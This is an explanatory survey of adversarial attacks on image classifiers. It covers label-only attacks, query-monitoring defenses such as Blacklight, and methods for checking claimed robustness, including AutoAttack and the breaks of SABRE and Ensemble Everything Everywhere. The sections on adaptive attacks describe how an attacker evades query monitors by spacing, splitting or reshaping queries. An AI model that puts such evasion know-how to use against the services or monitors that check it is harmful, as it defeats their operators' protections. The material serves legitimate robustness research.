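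Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attacks on a digit classifier that replaced 5 or 10 percent of its labels with other labels chosen at random. The table gives the median distance to the boundary in the direction each attack found, as a multiple of HopSkipJumpAttack's result without noise.

| Attack | No false labels | 5% false | 10% false | Median queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.75 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27,561 |
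| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1.00 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, votes of three | 0.97 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 42,009 |
| PopSkipJump | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 17,856 |

False labels made the Boundary Attack useless, even when it took the majority of three answers. PopSkipJump needed 14,270 queries without noise and a quarter more at a 5 percent error rate, close to what the formula predicts. At 10 percent, the formula predicts a 56 percent increase, but the measured count rose only 26 percent, to 17,931. The software allowed for just two background error rates, which may explain why the counts at 5 and 10 percent were so close.

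The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 and against published randomized defenses, including noise on the input, random cropping and dropout. After the same number of rounds, it found directions about as good as those that HopSkipJumpAttack found on the same models without randomness. But it needed more queries per round, and at high noise levels an attack could take a million queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used the models' true probabilities to place each final image on the boundary before measuring its distance. A real attacker would need more queries to check that the image fools the model most of the time.

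Byun and colleagues tested their own defense against a simpler countermeasure, majority voting. On CIFAR-10, with 200,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 46.6 percent of images using 20 queries per vote and 31.0 percent without voting. With 50,000 queries, voting made no real difference. Against the undefended network, the attack succeeded on 86.4 percent of images with only 2,000 queries. At Clarifai's old price, the attack would cost $4.80 an image without the noise and $480 with it, for about half the success rate.

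Byun and colleagues also argue that voting has a fundamental limit, because a network's average output on noisy copies of an image can differ from its output on the image itself. They cite as evidence that noise changed the label of 41 percent of queries when the attacker used votes of 20, up from 19 percent without voting. But the attack's success rate also rose with voting. The attacker has to fool the noisy model, not the original one, and a vote estimates the noisy model's usual output. It is more likely that noise changed more labels because voting kept the attack closer to the boundary, where noise changes the label almost half the time.

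### Remembering past queries

In a label-only attack, the attacker may send thousands of slightly different versions of one photograph, which ordinary users rarely do. A service can look for this pattern by keeping a record of past queries, which researchers call stateful detection. When it finds an attack, it can close the account or stop answering.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, trace query monitoring to a system by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The system used a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then compared that list with those from the same account's earlier queries. An attacker could avoid detection by splitting the queries across several accounts.

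Blacklight, a later system, compares each query with those from all accounts. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that a small perturbation leaves most of the rounded values unchanged. For example, if each bin covers 50 of the 256 levels, 110 and 112 both fall in the bin from 100 to 149. Blacklight then divides the rounded image into short blocks and computes a hash of each one, a compact code that is the same for identical blocks and almost always different for others. Searching for matching hashes is much faster than comparing whole images. If a new query shares enough hashes with an old one, Blacklight flags it.

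The main difficulty is that innocent images can also be alike, such as successive stills from a security camera. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of each of four kinds, with 50 images in each sequence. The attack sequences came from five attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack. These are the numbers of ImageNet sequences that each system flagged:

| Kind of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Lee and colleagues' system |
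|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one photograph | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Their own system adds a second check based on the model's scores, which the owner can see even if the service returns only labels. Each query in an attack depends on earlier replies, so the model's confidence tends to drift as the attack proceeds. For unrelated copies of a picture, it should vary without a pattern. Once the system has collected at least 15 similar queries, it applies a standard statistical test for correlation over time and raises an alarm only if it finds some. The system could still raise false alarms on some kinds of video, because footage of a car approaching or the light fading might also produce a steady drift.

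In a mixed stream of ordinary images, camera stills and attack queries, it wrongly flagged an average of 6 percent of the innocent ImageNet queries and almost none of the CIFAR-10 ones. Blacklight wrongly flagged 42 percent of the innocent ImageNet queries and 31 percent of the CIFAR-10 ones. Even 6 percent would be a lot for a busy service, although the test stream contained far more near-identical images than most services receive.

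### Attacks that adapt to the monitor

Similarity detectors are vulnerable because fast hash comparisons only approximate how alike two images are. An attacker can look for queries that are close enough to be useful but different enough to produce new hashes. Lee and colleagues modified the Boundary Attack to do this and evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings. A more general method, OARS, first tests how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then adapts an existing attack to keep its queries that far apart.

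In a test on 20 ImageNet photographs, HopSkipJumpAttack with OARS got past Blacklight and succeeded on 35 percent, and the Boundary Attack with OARS succeeded on 55 percent. When HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded, it needed about 23,000 queries, no more than it normally needs without a defense. Neither attack succeeded on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues' detector stopped both attacks on both datasets for 50,000 queries, because an attacker had to add so much noise to avoid detection that the labels were no longer useful. Lee and colleagues don't rule out that other attacks could succeed.

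Newer attacks are also harder to detect. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that Blacklight never detected a version of its attack with randomized queries on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues didn't test their system against this attack. Their system took an average of 45 queries to identify an attack on ImageNet, but the basic version of the newer attack needs a median of only 39 to fool an undefended ResNet-50. A monitor that needs dozens of similar queries may therefore identify the attack only after it has succeeded.

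An attacker can also leave long gaps between queries. Qin and colleagues point out that the service then has to store and search a long history. Lee and colleagues keep their records small by discarding the groups of similar queries that have gone longest without a new match, so a busy service might discard a slow attacker's earlier queries before the next one arrives.

### When a higher cost is worth having

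Noise and monitoring are most useful when the attacker has to send many queries to a service that the owner controls. Suya and colleagues list fees, rate limits and the risk of raising suspicion as practical constraints on such an attacker. If an attacker has to disguise many images and each needs a new search, even a tenfold increase in queries can make the attack unprofitable. The increase matters much less to someone who needs only one adversarial example and can reuse it until the owner changes the model.

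Some attackers face no such limits. Suya and colleagues give the example of an encrypted model running on the attacker's own hardware, where the attacker can't read the weights but can send as many queries as they like. Monitoring also has no earlier queries to compare if the attacker prepares an image on a substitute model and submits it once.

Noise provides only partial protection against an attacker with good substitutes. Byun and colleagues tested an attack that combines queries with gradients from two substitute models, this time limiting the largest change to any pixel. The success rates on ImageNet, leaving out images that the model misclassified from the start, were:

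| Defense | Attack success after 20,000 queries |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Noise with σ = 0.01 | 59.6% |
| Adversarial training | 55.6% |
| Both | 16.4% |

Byun and colleagues didn't adapt this attack to the noise, so the last figure probably overstates the protection. Still, the two defenses work in different ways, since adversarial training moves the boundary farther from many images and the noise makes the remaining errors harder to find.

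More noise can also move the boundary. In randomized smoothing, the owner classifies many copies of an image with added noise (σ is usually 0.25 or more) and returns the majority label. The owner can sometimes prove that no perturbation below a certain L2 size changes this label. The vote also gives the attacker a more reliable answer to each query, which Qin and colleagues count as a disadvantage, but the proof holds however many queries the attacker sends.

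## Label-only attacks as a test of claimed robustness

Researchers who test a new defense usually have the full model, but an attack that uses only the model's labels is still a useful check on their other attacks. When a gradient attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. If a label-only attack then succeeds on the same images, the gradient attack was too weak.

### What a label-only success proves

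An attacker with the full model can always ignore the weights and use only the labels, so a gradient attack that does worse than a label-only attack is weaker than it could be. The same reasoning applies when a transferred attack beats a direct one. Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to do worse than gradient-based ones almost every time, and they treat the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking.

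Masking can make a gradient attack fail where a black-box attack succeeds, but so can too few steps, steps of the wrong size, or a mistake in the attack's code. In all these cases the reported robust accuracy is too high. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to look at the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded and work out why the gradient attack failed, which often leads to a better gradient attack.

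Averages can hide the problem. In this invented example, the limit is 0.5, and two attacks on six images find adversarial examples at the following distances.

| Image | Gradient attack | Label-only attack | Closest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5 | none found | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 6 | none found | 0.45 | 0.45 |

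Within the limit, the gradient attack fools the model on four of the six images and the label-only attack on three. The gradient attack also has the smaller median distance, 0.275 against 0.525, so it looks stronger overall, as expected. But the label-only attack succeeds on images 5 and 6, where the gradient attack found nothing. Every image therefore has an adversarial example within the limit, and the model's robust accuracy is zero. A researcher who compared only the totals would miss this and report a robust accuracy of two in six, or 33 percent.

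Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The figure to report is

mean over x of [min over a of c(a, x)],

which is 0 in the example, and not

min over a of [mean over x of c(a, x)],

which is 33 percent. They allow for a very small number of images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. Most attacks involve some chance, so a researcher who finds one or two such images should first repeat the gradient attack from several random starting points.

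### From a proposal to a checklist

Brendel and colleagues proposed using label-only attacks to test claimed robustness when they introduced the Boundary Attack. Their test on distilled networks remains the clearest case of a label-only attack exposing masked gradients, although Carlini and Wagner had already broken distillation by other means. Brendel and colleagues also thought that label-only attacks might work well against randomized models, but false labels later turned out to be one of the Boundary Attack's main weaknesses.

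Brendel and Rauber then co-wrote a 2019 guide with Carlini and others, whose checklist for testing defenses includes the line "Try at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack." The guide lists the two separately because many gradient-free attacks use the model's scores, and a defense that thresholds its outputs can stop them. Label-only attacks are much slower, but a defense is less likely to block them by accident.

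The checklist puts this line under common pitfalls, not under the severe flaws that can invalidate a claim of robustness. The severe-flaws list does call for "some combination of black-box, transfer, and random-noise attacks", but a researcher can meet that requirement without a label-only attack. Carlini and colleagues also warn against applying the checklist mechanically. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and note that some of the strongest defenses at the time, including a well-known form of adversarial training, did not satisfy all of them.

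Some of their other checks take very little computation. Accuracy should fall as the perturbation limit rises, and an attack with many steps should beat an attack with one. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no model can do better than guessing. They also suggest checking directly, without gradients, by trying at least 10,000 random perturbations of each image.

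### Thirteen defenses and one missing check

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them, mostly with well-known techniques. By their account, the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But designers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own.

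One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask its gradients. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are largest, so the output jumps, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the output changes a short distance away.

The defense's designers argued that the strongest black-box test was to transfer adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy of 50 percent or less, and the designers claimed 50.0 percent with adversarial training and 13.1 percent without it. Tramèr and colleagues called the lack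 of score-based and label-only attacks the biggest concern about the evaluation.

The attack estimated the average gradient around an image from 20,000 random perturbations, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, the defense's accuracy was 0.16 percent with adversarial training and 0 percent without. Adversarial training works much better on an ordinary network, so the new layers had made it less effective.

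Another of the thirteen defenses combined several networks using an error-correcting code. Its designers plotted accuracy against the perturbation limit and cited the steep fall as evidence that they weren't masking gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40 percent at a limit of 0.5, where, by the grey-square argument, no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to numerically unstable logarithms in the implementation. After removing them and strengthening the attack, they reduced accuracy at a limit of 0.031 from the reported 57 percent to under 5 percent.

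### AutoAttack uses scores, not labels

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, made one kind of black-box check routine. It runs four attacks:

- projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes and the cross-entropy loss
- the same method with the difference of logits ratio, the loss that cancels oversized logits
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and no gradients

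AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models without random elements. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

Their results for individual attacks show how a black-box attack can both help with diagnosis and mislead. The table gives accuracy under attack for five of the models and leaves out FAB.

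| Model | Reported | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, logits ratio | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Network trained with a new loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Network with oversized logits, CIFAR-10 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Defense by Chan and others, CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
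| Network trained for provable robustness, MNIST | 96.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

For k-winners-take-all, Square Attack beat every gradient attack, and FAB didn't fool the network on any image it had classified correctly. The network's accuracy was 32.34 percent under the best gradient attack and 20.44 percent under Square Attack, so Square Attack succeeded where that gradient attack failed on at least 11.9 percent of the test images. Carlini and colleagues associate this pattern with gradient masking, although Square Attack uses scores, not just labels.

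In the next two rows, Square Attack beat the cross-entropy attack by a wide margin, but a gradient attack with a better loss did better still. The black-box result showed that the cross-entropy attack was faulty, and changing the loss fixed it. Tramèr and colleagues had studied the same new-loss defense and found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had worked against distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24 to 18 percent. When they instead pushed the network's internal features toward the target the defense had assigned to each class, accuracy fell below 0.5 percent.

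The fourth row shows the risk of relying on Square Attack alone. Square Attack left the network with 71 percent accuracy, while gradient attacks left it with almost none.

In the last row, Square Attack also did better than the gradient attacks, but the defense is sound. The network provably classifies at least 93.32 percent of the test digits correctly under any attack within the limit. The gradient attacks had missed a few adversarial examples, so the designers had overstated the accuracy by about two and a half points. When a black-box attack does better, the gradient attack has fallen short, but how much that matters depends on the size of the gap. Square Attack gave the best result, or tied for it, on all nine MNIST models in the study.

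AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack but not a label-only one. This matters for defenses such as AAA, which misdirect Square Attack but not label-only attacks. A model can enter the ranking on *RobustBench*, the main benchmark, without being tested against a label-only attack. Designers often omit this check from their own tests too, as with the Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense, both from 2026. The check is widely known and recommended, but neither the 2019 checklist nor *RobustBench* requires it for a claim of robustness.

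### SABRE

SABRE processes each image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11 percent of the time at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 29 percent for the previous best defense. IEEE S&P, a major computer-security conference, accepted the work in 2024. Carlini (2024) then broke four versions of it in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

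SABRE's designers ran no gradient-free or label-only attack, and their published results contained other warning signs. SABRE had 92.66 percent accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is impossible. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy was 83.57 percent without an attack and 95.68 percent under one. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot from the SABRE paper, pointed it to a particular paragraph or figure, and asked for a sign that the evaluation might be flawed. GPT-4 identified both problems with the accuracy figures, and Carlini checked its answers.

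The fault was in the evaluation code. SABRE's processing step was differentiable, but the code used the backward-pass approximation, which gave a worse gradient because it treated the step as if it did nothing. Carlini changed one line to restore the real gradient, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 5 percent at a perturbation limit of 0.3. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0 percent. The same change reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0 percent at a limit of 8/255.

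A label-only attack might well have revealed this earlier, because the faulty line affected the gradient but not the labels. But Carlini didn't run one, and SABRE's code includes an option for random processing that could have disrupted it.

The designers answered with three more versions:

| Version | What hid the gradient | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | A rounding function with a slope of the wrong sign almost everywhere | Approximate its gradient | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
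| Third | Rounding to eight levels, with a slope of zero | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | Gradient steps that raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The second version kept some robustness on MNIST, where it rounded every pixel to black or white. Carlini's attack succeeded on only 21 percent of the digits. The robustness came from the rounding, since a change of at most 0.3 can't move a fully black or white pixel past the midpoint. Earlier work that used the same rounding without the rest of SABRE reported an attack success rate of 13 percent, so SABRE had made the rounding less effective.

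### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defense by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, looked more convincing. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise and feeds them to a network together. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax, which prevents a single very confident layer from deciding the label. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores. For each class, it returns the third-highest of the resulting values.

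Its designers reported robust accuracies of 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. An unlimited attack toward the class "cat" produced pictures with cat-like features, as often happens with robust models. This suggested that the gradients were informative.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) used two existing tests to detect gradient masking in the defense. The researchers first plotted the loss around an image and found it full of sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the defense's randomness. They then planted adversarial examples in a modified copy of the model and ran the original attack on it, which found them only 60 percent of the time.

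The next step was to build better attacks. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained with the published code, measured on 100 images from each dataset.

| Attack, with a limit of 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same attack, made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
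| Gradients also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The copy in the fourth row averages the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax. Adversarial examples made on this copy worked better against the real defense than examples made on the defense itself. As when a label-only attack succeeds, an attack that avoided the defense's own gradient beat one that used it.

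Zhang and colleagues didn't run a label-only attack, and the random noise might have defeated one. Square Attack, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, hadn't revealed the weakness. AutoAttack as a whole left 61.8 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, so Square Attack can't have left fewer.

The first version of this evaluation had its own bug, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so some perturbations were far too large. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and tested them on the original defense with a separate program. Readers can check any claimed success this way, including one from a label-only attack, because they need only the image, its distance from the original and the model's label.

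### When the label-only attack fails

A failure is harder to check. The attack may have found no adversarial example because none existed, or because it ran out of queries, received random labels that misdirected its search, or used bad settings.

The number of queries is the most common constraint. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but that it isn't unusual for black-box attacks to need more than 100,000 queries. They suggest doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack hadn't finished. A researcher who gives the Boundary Attack the same number of steps as a gradient attack will usually stop it long before it gets close to the original image.

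REGroup, a defense by Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020), takes an ordinary trained network and replaces its final decision with a vote in which each of the last five layers ranks all the classes. Built on ResNet-50, it correctly classified 71, 50 and 36 percent of adversarial examples from three gradient-free attacks. The 50 percent was for the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. Tiwari and colleagues wrote that the defense's good performance against both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks "shows REGroup is not masking the gradients".

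The experiment can't support that conclusion. Tiwari and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack for only 500 iterations, while Brendel and colleagues needed 1.2 million predictions to reach convergence on the same type of network. The attack also seems to have followed the original network's decision boundary instead of REGroup's, because Tiwari and colleagues counted only images on which it had fooled the original network, then reported how many of those REGroup classified correctly. If so, the experiment measured how well adversarial examples transfer from the original network to REGroup, and half of them transferred.

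Label-only attacks can also fail because a defense is randomized. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The ME-Net paper reported that the defense withstood the Boundary Attack and a score-based attack, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks do badly against any randomized defense. Croce and Hein used gradients averaged over the randomness to reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained ME-Net from the reported 52.8 percent to 26.3 percent.

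Averaging over repeated predictions doesn't always make a black-box attack effective. For random models, Croce and Hein changed Square Attack to accept a step only if it helped on average over 20 predictions. One randomized CIFAR-10 defense still had 78.61 percent accuracy under this attack, compared with 48.81 percent under a gradient attack. The gradient attack did better, as it should, but the black-box attack was so weak that its failure is little evidence of whether better gradient attacks exist.

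### Planting an error for the attack to find

Zhang and colleagues' second test came from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. It builds a model that certainly has an adversarial example within the limit, and then checks whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the researcher:

1. Makes many slightly altered copies of the image, most of them well inside the perturbation limit and at least one exactly at the limit.
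2. Keeps the defended network but replaces its last layer with a new one that has two classes.
3. Trains the new layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in the other.
4. Runs the attack under evaluation on the modified network, starting from the original image.

If the new layer separates the copies perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example. An attack that finds none of them is too weak to test the original defense. The researcher also runs a random search with about the same number of queries. If it succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find and the researcher has to make the test harder.

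Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the published evaluations of thirteen defenses, and eleven failed. In one that failed, the original attack found a planted example for only 4 percent of images. Some of the network's normalisation layers had kept updating during the attack, which changed the model. After the researchers fixed this and increased the number of steps, the attack got a perfect score on the test and reduced the defense's accuracy from 60.15 percent to 1 percent or less.

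The test doesn't depend on the type of attack, so a researcher could also use it on a label-only attack with the planned number of queries. If an attack can't find a planted example in 500 steps, its failure on the real defense shouldn't count as evidence of robustness. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two of the thirteen evaluations passed despite being flawed. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

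### Adaptive attacks and proofs

A label-only attack can be run on almost any classifier without knowing how it works, so it is a convenient check, but it is often slow or weak. An adaptive attack takes more effort. Tramèr and colleagues read each defense's paper and code, guessed which part was causing attacks to fail, and changed the loss or the search method to suit. No single method would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated.

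Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. Their attack moves along the decision boundary, as the Boundary Attack does, but uses the model's gradient to choose each step. Gradients tend to be more reliable near the boundary. In the saturated one-pixel example, the computed gradient is exactly zero at x = 0, but the loss has a slope of 500 at the boundary, x = 0.7, where both classes have a probability of one half. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the combined attack found adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

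Tramèr and colleagues used this attack on a defense that trains several networks to disagree. The designers had reported 48 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.01. Projected gradient descent with larger steps lowered accuracy to 26 percent. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10 percent, and repeating the descent three times lowered it to 7 percent. Running that method longer did not seem to lower it further. Starting from the far side of the boundary reduced accuracy to 5 percent, and a few repetitions reduced it to zero.

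Even a well-designed adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a proof gives a lower bound that hidden gradients and query limits don't affect. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that most of the methods work only on networks designed for them, and that the best unproven defenses in 2019 had much higher estimated robustness. A proof also covers only the images someone has checked, not the new ones a deployed model will receive.

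A proof gives a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a strong attack gives an upper bound. For the provably robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, the proof covers 93.32 percent of the 10,000 test digits, and 93.96 percent survived all four attacks. That leaves 64 digits for which nobody has proved the network safe or found an adversarial example.
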